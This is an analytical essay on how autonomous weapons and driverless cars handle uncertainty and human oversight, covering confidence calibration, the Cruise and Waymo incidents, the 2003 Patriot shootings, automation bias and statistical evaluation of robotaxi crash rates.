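Arkin's argument is strongest for a soldier at a checkpoint, who may fire at an approaching car because waiting could get him killed. It is weaker for drones, because an FPV pilot usually sits kilometres from the target and is in no danger from it. Replacing the pilot with software therefore removes less fear than the argument suggests, though a pilot can still be angry or exhausted. The absence of emotion also doesn't help if the software cannot recognise a wounded man.

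People sometimes show mercy that nobody planned for. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. Its operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he reached Ukrainian lines alive. Now that this has happened, developers could write a rule for it.

### Jamming and speed

Military supporters of letting machines choose targets often argue that they have no choice. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, and quotes one as saying "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". A senior American special operations officer was more cautious, and said troops must be careful that AI delivers violence only where they intend it.

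Jamming is a good reason to use terminal guidance or fibre-optic drones. Letting the machine select the target helps only when the pilot cannot see the target at all, for example because it is beyond the reach of a cable and jamming covers the whole approach. Even then, it is an overstatement to say that an army has "no alternative" to machine selection. It can still attack fixed coordinates or leave the target alone, though those may be bad options in a war of survival.

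Whether a person has time to approve each strike depends on the target. RBC-Ukraine says that two people will run Kokhanovskyy's battery of 64 interceptors, with an operator giving the final command. If 30 attack drones approach at 50 metres a second and each person needs five seconds to approve a target, the two finish in 75 seconds, during which the drones fly 3.75 kilometres. That is acceptable if radar detects the drones 20 kilometres away. A missile that appears 8 kilometres away at 800 metres a second leaves only ten seconds for the whole response, which is why some ships have guns that select incoming missiles by themselves while a sailor supervises.

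A parked lorry doesn't create that kind of emergency. If the army worries that its whole targeting process is slower than the enemy's, it may lose the control it wants to keep by speeding that process up. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* suggests that autonomous systems may need to run at human speed so that people can intervene. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that if each side automates because the other has, their software could escalate a fight before anyone can stop it.

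### When nobody chose the target

The ICRC's central objection is that the user doesn't know the specific target, time or place of the strike, and better recognition would not change that. A drone that identifies tanks perfectly may still attack a tank that has stopped beside a clinic, when the commander would have waited.

Artillery crews, like commanders of autonomous drones, often don't know exactly whom they will hit. But they choose the point of aim, and the shell usually lands within a minute or two. A commander knows nearly as much when a drone may attack only one column of tanks in an empty field during the next ten minutes. The ICRC (2019) says the problem grows as a weapon is allowed to operate for longer and over a wider area, so it is a matter of degree. The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, and its case for that is much stronger, because a person's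 legal status can change faster than any commander can predict.

Some military lawyers reply that the rules on precautions require a certain analysis, but not that a human perform it. If a machine someday does the analysis as well as an officer, they see no legal reason to prefer the officer. The ICRC points out that the protocol applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people. That wording supports the ICRC, but not decisively, since a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also planned an attack. The wording also doesn't specify how much the commander must know about each strike.

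The ICRC holds that whoever launches the weapon remains accountable for a mistaken strike. To hold that person to account, investigators need to know what the weapon detected and why it struck. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video.

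## When the machine should stop or ask a person

A driverless car that can't interpret a scene can stop or send a question to a member of staff. To do either, its software must first detect that it may be wrong. Neural networks are poor at this, and they get worse at it in unfamiliar scenes, where they also make more mistakes.

### What a confidence score is worth

A recognition network gives each label on its list a raw number, and a standard formula turns these numbers into scores that add up to 100%. With only two labels, whose raw numbers are a and b, the score for the first is

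1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T))

T, called the temperature, is normally 1. If a network's raw outputs are 4 for "lorry" and 1 for "tank", its score for "lorry" is 95%. With T set to 2, that score falls to 82%, although "lorry" still has the higher score.

A network is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Engineers check this by grouping test cases by score and comparing each group's average score with its share of right answers. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues at Cornell University found that modern networks tended to be overconfident, and that using a separate set of examples to choose a better T corrected most of this overconfidence.

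The correction holds only for the mix of cases the engineers used. Suppose 95% of them show clear weather and 5% show snow. Among cases scored at 90%, the network is right 92% of the time in clear weather and 52% of the time in snow. The average is 90%, so the network looks perfectly calibrated. On a snowy day, though, a case scored at 90% has only about an even chance of being right, and the machine can't detect this from the score alone.

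In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several ways of estimating confidence on images. As they corrupted the images more heavily, calibration got worse with every method. Adjusting T beforehand helped little, and averaging the answers of several separately trained networks worked best. The Air Force recogniser that reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time is an extreme case of the same problem.

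### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network's scores for its labels must add up to 100%, so a network with no label for a combine harvester still divides the full 100% among the labels it has. Engineers can add a separate check on whether an input resembles the training data.

The simplest check is to treat a low value for the network's highest confidence score as a warning. This catches some odd inputs, but in 2015 Anh Nguyen and colleagues produced images that look like static or abstract patterns to people and that a network labelled with more than 99% confidence. Engineers can also train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs differ. The outputs usually match for familiar pictures and often differ for strange ones. But networks trained on the same examples may all make the same mistake with equal confidence.

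Another approach is to train a model to estimate how probable each input is, and to flag the improbable ones. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2019 that such models can assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles did this with pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data. The house numbers were probably easier to predict because they have less detail.

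Every street is also slightly new, so these checks raise false alarms. If a check examined one scene a second and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, a car would get a false alarm about every 17 minutes. The checks can miss an unusual situation if the objects in it are familiar. When Waymo's cars entered closed lanes, the cones and lorries there were ordinary, so a check for strange objects could easily have missed that their arrangement closed the road.

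Even with a good estimate of its own error, the car needs a rule for using it. If p is the chance that carrying on is a mistake, C the cost of that mistake and D the cost of stopping to ask, the car should ask when

p · C > D

If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as having to ask a person, the car should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 0.1%. Engineers would then have to know that when the network gives a score of 99.9%, it is right 999 times in 1,000. In 3,000 such cases, a network that was right 99.9% of the time would make three errors on average, and one that was right 99.8% of the time would make six. That difference is small enough to arise by chance, so 3,000 cases can't reliably distinguish the two.

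### The Cruise crash

When an automated driving system cannot continue, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. A car that stops in its lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. To pull over instead, the car has to find a clear space and drive to it, using the same recognition and prediction that may have just failed.

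On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

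The Cruise car's software had tracked her across its lane and predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but it did not account for a possible collision between them. It stopped tracking her two seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and after that it recognised her only intermittently. According to Koopman, the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. It braked half a second later, for an obstacle it had not identified, and hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath.

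About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again to pull over, because the software had classified the collision as a side impact. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found three errors behind this decision: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position.

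The car might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet, but her body held one wheel back until it spun. The software treated the spinning wheel as a fault and stopped the car. A side camera had shown her feet and lower legs throughout. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving, and could see that something was badly wrong. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without their approval. Such a rule would have to apply after any impact, not just one with a pedestrian, because the software no longer detected the pedestrian here. But then a car with a scraped door might sit in a fast lane until staff responded. Stopping is usually worth the delay on a 25 mph city street, but much less clearly on a freeway. In November 2023 Cruise recalled its 950 cars to make them stay put after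 collisions like this one.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials the day after the crash, according to the law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. In those meetings Cruise played or tried to play the video, often over a poor connection, and did not mention the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

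### Asking remote staff

Every American operator of driverless cars employs remote assistance staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the car's software sends staff a specific question when it needs information, and can use or reject the answer. The staff do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026 about 70 people were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), half of them work in Arizona or Michigan and half in the Philippines. A team based in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police.

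Helping a car remotely is different from driving it remotely, although the line is blurred at Tesla. The company told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office's inquiry into seven companies. All seven refused to say how often their cars need help.

Staff numbers don't show how often the cars ask for help either. If each question takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer about 1.4 million a week. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, so that many people could handle up to about one question every three miles. The true rate is presumably far lower, but only the companies know it.

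The senator's office also worries about delay. The median one-way delay between a Waymo car and its remote staff is 150 milliseconds for staff in America and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. The report cites research that found a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay matters when someone is steering a moving car, but very little when the car is stationary and a person needs several seconds to read and answer its question. A shortage of staff can cause far longer delays.

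### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone must stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) claims that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that a spike in requests created a backlog, and that some cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

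The cars coped fairly well at first. The Voice of San Francisco reports that more cars requested checks as the evening went on and they reached more junctions with dark signals. At a city hearing in March, a Waymo director said the scale of the blackout, combined with the software's caution at dark signals, had caused the difficulty.

A queue can grow quickly under these conditions. Suppose 70 staff each answer two questions a minute, or 140 in all. If 1,000 cars each ask once every five minutes, 200 questions arrive every minute and the backlog grows by 60. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting and a new question takes more than four minutes to reach a staff member. The waiting cars block junctions, which delays other traffic and probably causes further questions.

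People trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called that hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Local News Matters reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars became inoperable. That figure may include cars that Waymo had instructed to pull over, since the company suspended its service and parked the fleet during the evening.

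Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The distinction is useful, but the software was partly at fault too. Its rule for asking suited a single car at a single broken light, where a question takes a few seconds of somebody's time (D in the formula above). The rule ignored that D rises in a blackout with every other car that asks, a flaw that more staff would have hidden.

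Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power outages so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks, and Waymo has not published how often those checks caught a mistake.

A stopped car also needs somebody to move it. After a shooting in Austin, an ambulance had to find another way round a stopped Waymo car. Axios reports that a police officer, with Waymo's help, took nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and then drove the car into a garage. The police said the delay had no serious consequences. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that both the city and Waymo think the company relies too much on emergency crews to move its cars.

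### The school buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children getting off, and continued along its other side past the stop arm. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the regulator, NHTSA, judged that other such incidents had probably occurred, given how many miles the cars drive.

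Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo told NHTSA that, after this change, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus might then classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. So the rule against holding up priority vehicles could override the rule to stay stopped for the bus's signal.

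Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, with no collisions. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district had already counted 20 citations by 1 December, and that there were six incidents in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car moved off while a student was crossing in front of it. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses, and says the company refused.

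The violations continued after the update. School Transportation News reported a total of 24 in Austin by mid-January. One of them, on 12 January, had a different immediate cause.

At about 7:55 that morning, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was loading children on East Oltorf Street. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) says the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. A fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Another car followed, making six in all. Nobody was hurt.

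Waymo's assurance that its cars can reject advice did not help here. Whether a car should reject an answer depends on the probability its software assigned beforehand. Suppose the software puts the chance that a bus's signals are active at 95%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. In 10,000 encounters, 9,500 buses have active signals, and agents wrongly answer "No" for 190 of them. The other 500 buses don't, and agents correctly answer "No" for 490. Of the 680 "No" answers, 190 are wrong, or 28%. So even after a very reliable agent answers "No", the car should stay where it is or ask someone else.

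Waymo has not disclosed the car's confidence level or how much weight the car gives an agent's answer. The senator's office asks whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Both seem unlikely for someone working in Michigan, and an ordinary human mistake would explain the answer just as well. The NTSB is still investigating. Audacy reports that the NTSB is also looking into another illegal pass in Austin, on 25 March, and into Waymo cars that drove past lowered railway crossing arms.

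In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had fixed the defect. The agency noted that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reports.

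Eight months without a citation is encouraging, though that period includes the summer holidays. Someone must also record a violation and pursue it before a citation is issued, and the first event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to one. Incidents after the update are equally dangerous to children boarding the bus whatever their cause, but they don't prove that the original repair failed, because the wrong answer of 12 January could have caused one even if the repair had worked perfectly.

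### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the best-documented failures of supervision in war, people deferred to mistaken machines, whereas on the road in Austin a machine deferred to a mistaken person. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three men. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control computer and missile launchers. In one mode the crew must order each shot, and in another the computer fires unless the crew intervenes.

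The British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March when a battery mistook it for a missile. The computer had classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The crew had only limited information about which aircraft were in the air because the battery's own communications equipment was still in transit.

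The operators had about a minute to decide, and they fired at the jet. The inquiry concluded that they had followed their rules, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed if they had waited. Their training had focused on recognising threats and covered little about false alarms.

The second case shows how little control supervision may give. On 2 April another battery's computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

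A review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that crews had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack. But the allies flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at targets the batteries were defending. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that knew this would have had good reason to doubt an alarm with nothing else to support it. Waiting for more evidence was also risky, however. The batteries intercepted most or all of the nine missiles, and a crew that always waited might have let one through.

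### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output in place of other evidence. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured it in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, where the gauges were always accurate. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. They noticed about 59% of the events the aid failed to mention, while students without the aid noticed 97% of them. When the gauges contradicted the aid's advice, students followed the advice about 65% of the time.

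Students in a laboratory have little to lose, but an earlier simulator study found similar mistakes among professional airline pilots. Experience with the technology may help somewhat. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 people in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or a computer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to use it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the results are only indirect evidence about trained crews.

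Some of this bias is a reasonable way to save effort. If a machine is right 99 times in 100, so is an operator who approves everything. To catch the one mistake, the operator has to examine all 100 cases, and most of that work changes nothing. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners looking and shows which of them have stopped. An army could do the same in training, but hardly during an attack.

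Lack of time makes careful checking even harder. Suppose a drone locks onto a vehicle 500 metres away and approaches at 25 metres a second, and jamming cuts the link when the drone is 200 to 300 metres from the target. The operator has 8 to 12 seconds to notice a mistake and call the drone off. That may be enough time to spot a bus beside the target, but not to find out what a building is.

Drivers have trouble with sudden handovers too. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening, and the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At 65 mph, a car covers about 750 metres in 26 seconds, so a Level 3 car needs to ask early and a Level 4 car has to manage without asking the passenger.

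### When nobody can answer

A car that loses contact with its remote staff can usually stop and wait without doing much harm. Several of the companies that answered the senator's office said their cars pull over if they can't get a timely reply. Pulling over may block a street, and the Cruise crash showed that it can do far more serious harm.

Terminal guidance is designed to finish an attack after the drone loses its link to the operator, so the operator can't confirm that the target is still the right one. A quadcopter can hover for a while, but it may not last long within range of enemy fire, and a fixed-wing drone can't stop in the air. The ten Ukrainian drones sent to find their own targets near Bakhmut had no link from the start. Without a link, the only fallback is an abort condition that someone wrote before launch.

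Aborting an attack can also cause problems. The drone still carries a warhead, which may lie unexploded in a field until a farmer finds it, or the drone may land intact and let the enemy recover its software. People can also deliberately make a machine stop or abort. In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. An army that knew a drone turned away from white flags or red crosses would be tempted to misuse them, since the drone can't distinguish honest use from false. Such misuse would be a war crime in many circumstances.

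The rule for asking, p · C > D, also works for aborting, with D as the loss from giving up the attack. When a cheap drone attacks a parked lorry, D is small, so the software should turn away even if p, its chance of being wrong, is low. D is much larger if the target is a gun about to fire on the army's own troops. In both cases the software has to estimate p, and camouflage or an unfamiliar angle can make that estimate far too low.

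## What crash rates and hit rates can show

Since a machine's estimate of its own error can be badly wrong, outsiders mostly judge driverless cars by crashes per mile and attack drones by the share of strikes that succeed. People often quote these rates without explaining what they divided by.

### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a car is involved in deaths at an average rate of r per mile, and each death is independent of the others. The chance that a fleet of such cars drives m miles without a death is

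e^(−r·m)

If that chance is only 5%, a fleet that does get through m miles without a death is probably safer than r. Setting the chance equal to 1 − confidence and solving for m gives

miles = −ln(1 − confidence) / r

Kalra and Paddock applied this to the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is about 3, so a fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than average. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show that a car is safe enough before people start using it.

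Even a fleet with half the average death rate would usually fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of having none. After one death, the fleet would need a total of about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and after two it would need about 580 million.

Miles driven are only part of the evidence. A researcher's post to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes a calculation of how much the driving adds to the confidence people had beforehand. Suppose a new car's true rate is either 0.5 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who began 50% sure that it was the safer kind should now be 82% sure, and someone who began 80% sure should be 95% sure. Good engineering evidence raises that starting confidence and so reduces the miles needed, but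 someone has to judge how good the evidence is.

Software updates raise a harder problem because the formula assumes that r stays the same. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) quotes Philip Koopman as saying that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, also doubts that it makes sense to combine data from early and late versions. Waymo replies that it tests every major update on roads and in simulation before release. It adds on its safety page that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a useful comparison.

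This matters more for death rates than for injury rates. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet takes about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and its software changes much more often than that, so no single version will ever have a meaningful death rate. But the fleet has about 11 injury crashes every four weeks, so an update that doubled the rate would usually stand out within a month or so. Koopman's reset is therefore practical for injuries, and Waymo could publish recent rates beside the pooled ones.

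### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo publishes these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | 95% confidence interval | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | 82% |
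| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | 82% |

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the number of crashes reasonably well. The intervals here come from applying Waymo's stated method to the approximate crash counts behind its rates, which are 3, 80 and 183. Chance alone cannot explain differences this large. Even at the top of its interval, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 85% below the benchmark. But the intervals account only for chance, and a badly chosen benchmark would bias every figure in the same direction.

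The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Both the benchmark and Waymo's rate count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A company that compared its own fleet's crashes per mile with the rate of one crash per 200 miles would make its cars look twice as bad as they were.

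Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for location. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 5, the rate people would have with that mix of driving. A Waymo rate of 1 would then be 80% below the benchmark instead of 67%.

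This adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the results depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, and nearly all of that difference comes from the estimates for human drivers.

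Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes don't reach the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags, although some of those crashes probably go unreported too, so its results in those categories look less favorable than they would with a correction.

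The count of serious crashes may be too low, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify them and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. With only three confirmed cases, a few missing ones would matter, though if there were really six, the reduction would still be about 90%.

These methods have passed peer review, most recently in a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since used the same methods to update the results on its website, and about four fifths of the miles in the current figures came after that study.

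### An independent count

Waymo employees wrote or co-wrote those papers, and the company benefits from a good result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, did its own analysis. Its preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. The researchers removed many duplicates, along with events such as a parking-gate arm hitting a car, which left 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles.

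Waymo corrects for under-reporting by adding estimated unreported crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues instead removed crashes from the driverless total. They read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the crashes.

Sixty-four of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for people driving in the same areas. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). This is very close to Waymo's own figure, although the two methods correct for under-reporting in opposite ways.

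The researchers' reading of the descriptions was subjective, but even if they had wrongly dismissed as many Waymo crashes as they kept, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

Estimates for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but over very few miles. Part of the San Francisco gap arises because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries. The benchmark may also contribute, because Teoh and colleagues used a whole urban area, including suburbs that are easier to drive in than the streets where Waymo is busiest. A gap this large is a good reason not to rely on any single city's percentage.

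IIHS also had to use Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions. Liu told Zipper that he has not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lack the raw data. Waymo disputes this and points to the crash lists and mileage by location that anyone can download from its site. The crash lists are easier to check than the mileage, since police and injured people keep records too. But if Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the calculated reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to about 80%.

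Waymo doesn't seem to be at fault in most of its remaining crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and judged that the company probably could not have prevented most of them. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the company claims only 48% fewer of them than human drivers have, compared with 96% fewer crashes at junctions. A car can do little about a distracted driver behind it, although braking without good reason makes a rear-end crash more likely.

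### The choice of comparison

The average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Electrek's *Waymo is 2/3 safer than a human driver, says IIHS* suggests comparing robotaxis with people driving as well as they can. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive people, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Suppose impaired drivers cover 2% of the miles and have 20% of the injury crashes. Everyone else's injury crash rate would then be about 18% below the average, and Waymo's would still be 78% below theirs. Impairment would have to account for far more than 20% of human injury crashes to close the gap.

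Newer cars are generally safer, but that explains little of the difference between Waymo's cars and human-driven ones. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury insurance claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than human-driven models from 2018 to 2021.

Taxi drivers might be a more natural comparison than private motorists. An Impact NYC report on robotaxis in New York claimed that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the city's taxis and hired cars but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller (2026) calls the claim wrong. There is some reason to agree with him, because Waymo has had only three serious crashes. With so few, its rate would be clearly higher than another fleet's only if the other fleet had fewer than about one serious crash in 440 million miles. Either Impact NYC used a broader definition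 of a serious crash for Waymo, or it made a mistake.

Crash rates also depend on which roads the cars use. The figures exclude freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, which is fair, but they therefore provide no evidence about freeways, where Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes in 2026. Away from freeways, Waymo's cars tend to use slower streets than human drivers do. Electrek reports that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with the lowest speed limits, compared with 8% of human crashes. Crashes on slow streets are milder whoever is driving, and weighting the benchmark by location only partly corrects for this.

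Another difficulty, Koopman notes, is that nobody can be hurt inside an empty car. About half of Waymo's mileage in California is without a passenger. An ordinary taxi always has a driver and carries a passenger about half the time, so it averages 1.5 people aboard, while a Waymo car averages 0.5. He would therefore expect a third as much harm to occupants in Waymo cars as in taxis, even if the driving were equally good.

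Empty seats probably improve Waymo's injury figures somewhat, but they can't be the main reason for them. The figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and pedestrian injuries are down by 93%. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and crashes in which they deploy are down by about as much as injury crashes.

Missy Cummings objects that Waymo's results include the work of its remote staff. She wrote that a safety claim is incomplete without "information on the nature of human babysitting". Waymo points to an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, which found that its remote assistance follows the industry's best practices. Whether the software or a remote worker prevented a crash doesn't matter to a passenger deciding whether to get in, but it matters for predicting what happens when the staff can't keep up, as in the San Francisco power cut. An audit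 of procedures isn't enough to predict that, but figures on how often staff correct a mistake would be.

### Too few deaths

By January 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, neither of which they directly caused. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, points out that this is a higher death rate than American drivers have, which is about one death per 80 million miles.

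The difference could easily be due to chance. At the national rate, a fleet driving 127 million miles would have 1.6 deaths on average, and two or more nearly half the time. Raifman's calculation is also somewhat unfair to Waymo. The national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, while he counts every death in a crash involving a Waymo car against Waymo's miles alone, even if other vehicles were involved. Raifman, Koopman and Trent Victor, Waymo's head of safety research, all accept that Waymo has not driven far enough for a clear conclusion.

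Waymo puts deaths and serious injuries in one category. This makes statistical sense because serious injuries are much more common than deaths, and Waymo says it will report deaths separately once it has enough miles. The combined figure makes it fairly likely that Waymo's cars also reduce deaths, since most things that prevent serious crashes prevent fatal ones. But it can't rule out a rare fault that kills people without causing many lesser injuries. Liu suggests that deaths and serious injuries might not fall together, for example because robotaxi passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts.

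Koopman estimates that clear comparisons will take about two billion miles. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman wrote in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company might need 20 years without a death just to show that it was no worse than average. Waymo now gives 500,000 rides a week. At this pace it would reach two billion miles in a little over eight years, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

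Fewer deaths per mile need not mean fewer deaths overall, because cheap and pleasant robotaxis may lead people to travel more. If a Waymo car has 18% as many injury crashes per mile as a human driver, it would need to drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaces before crashes increased. Waymo's own estimate, that total driving would have to increase by more than 80% to cancel an 80% reduction in crashes, is therefore too low. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk may replace no human driving, and then every mile adds some risk.

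### What crash counts leave out

A car can drive dangerously for a long time without hitting anyone. In June 2026 CNN reported that it had reviewed police reports, calls for service, city records and videos, and found hundreds of incidents in which everyday situations confused Waymo's cars (*Iran Denies Deadly Kuwait Airport Strike, Blames U.S. Missile*, 2026, the transcript of a news programme that also covered Waymo). In Austin a car appeared to cross a double yellow line and drive on the wrong side of the road. In Phoenix one drove onto light rail tracks, and its passenger got out as a train approached.

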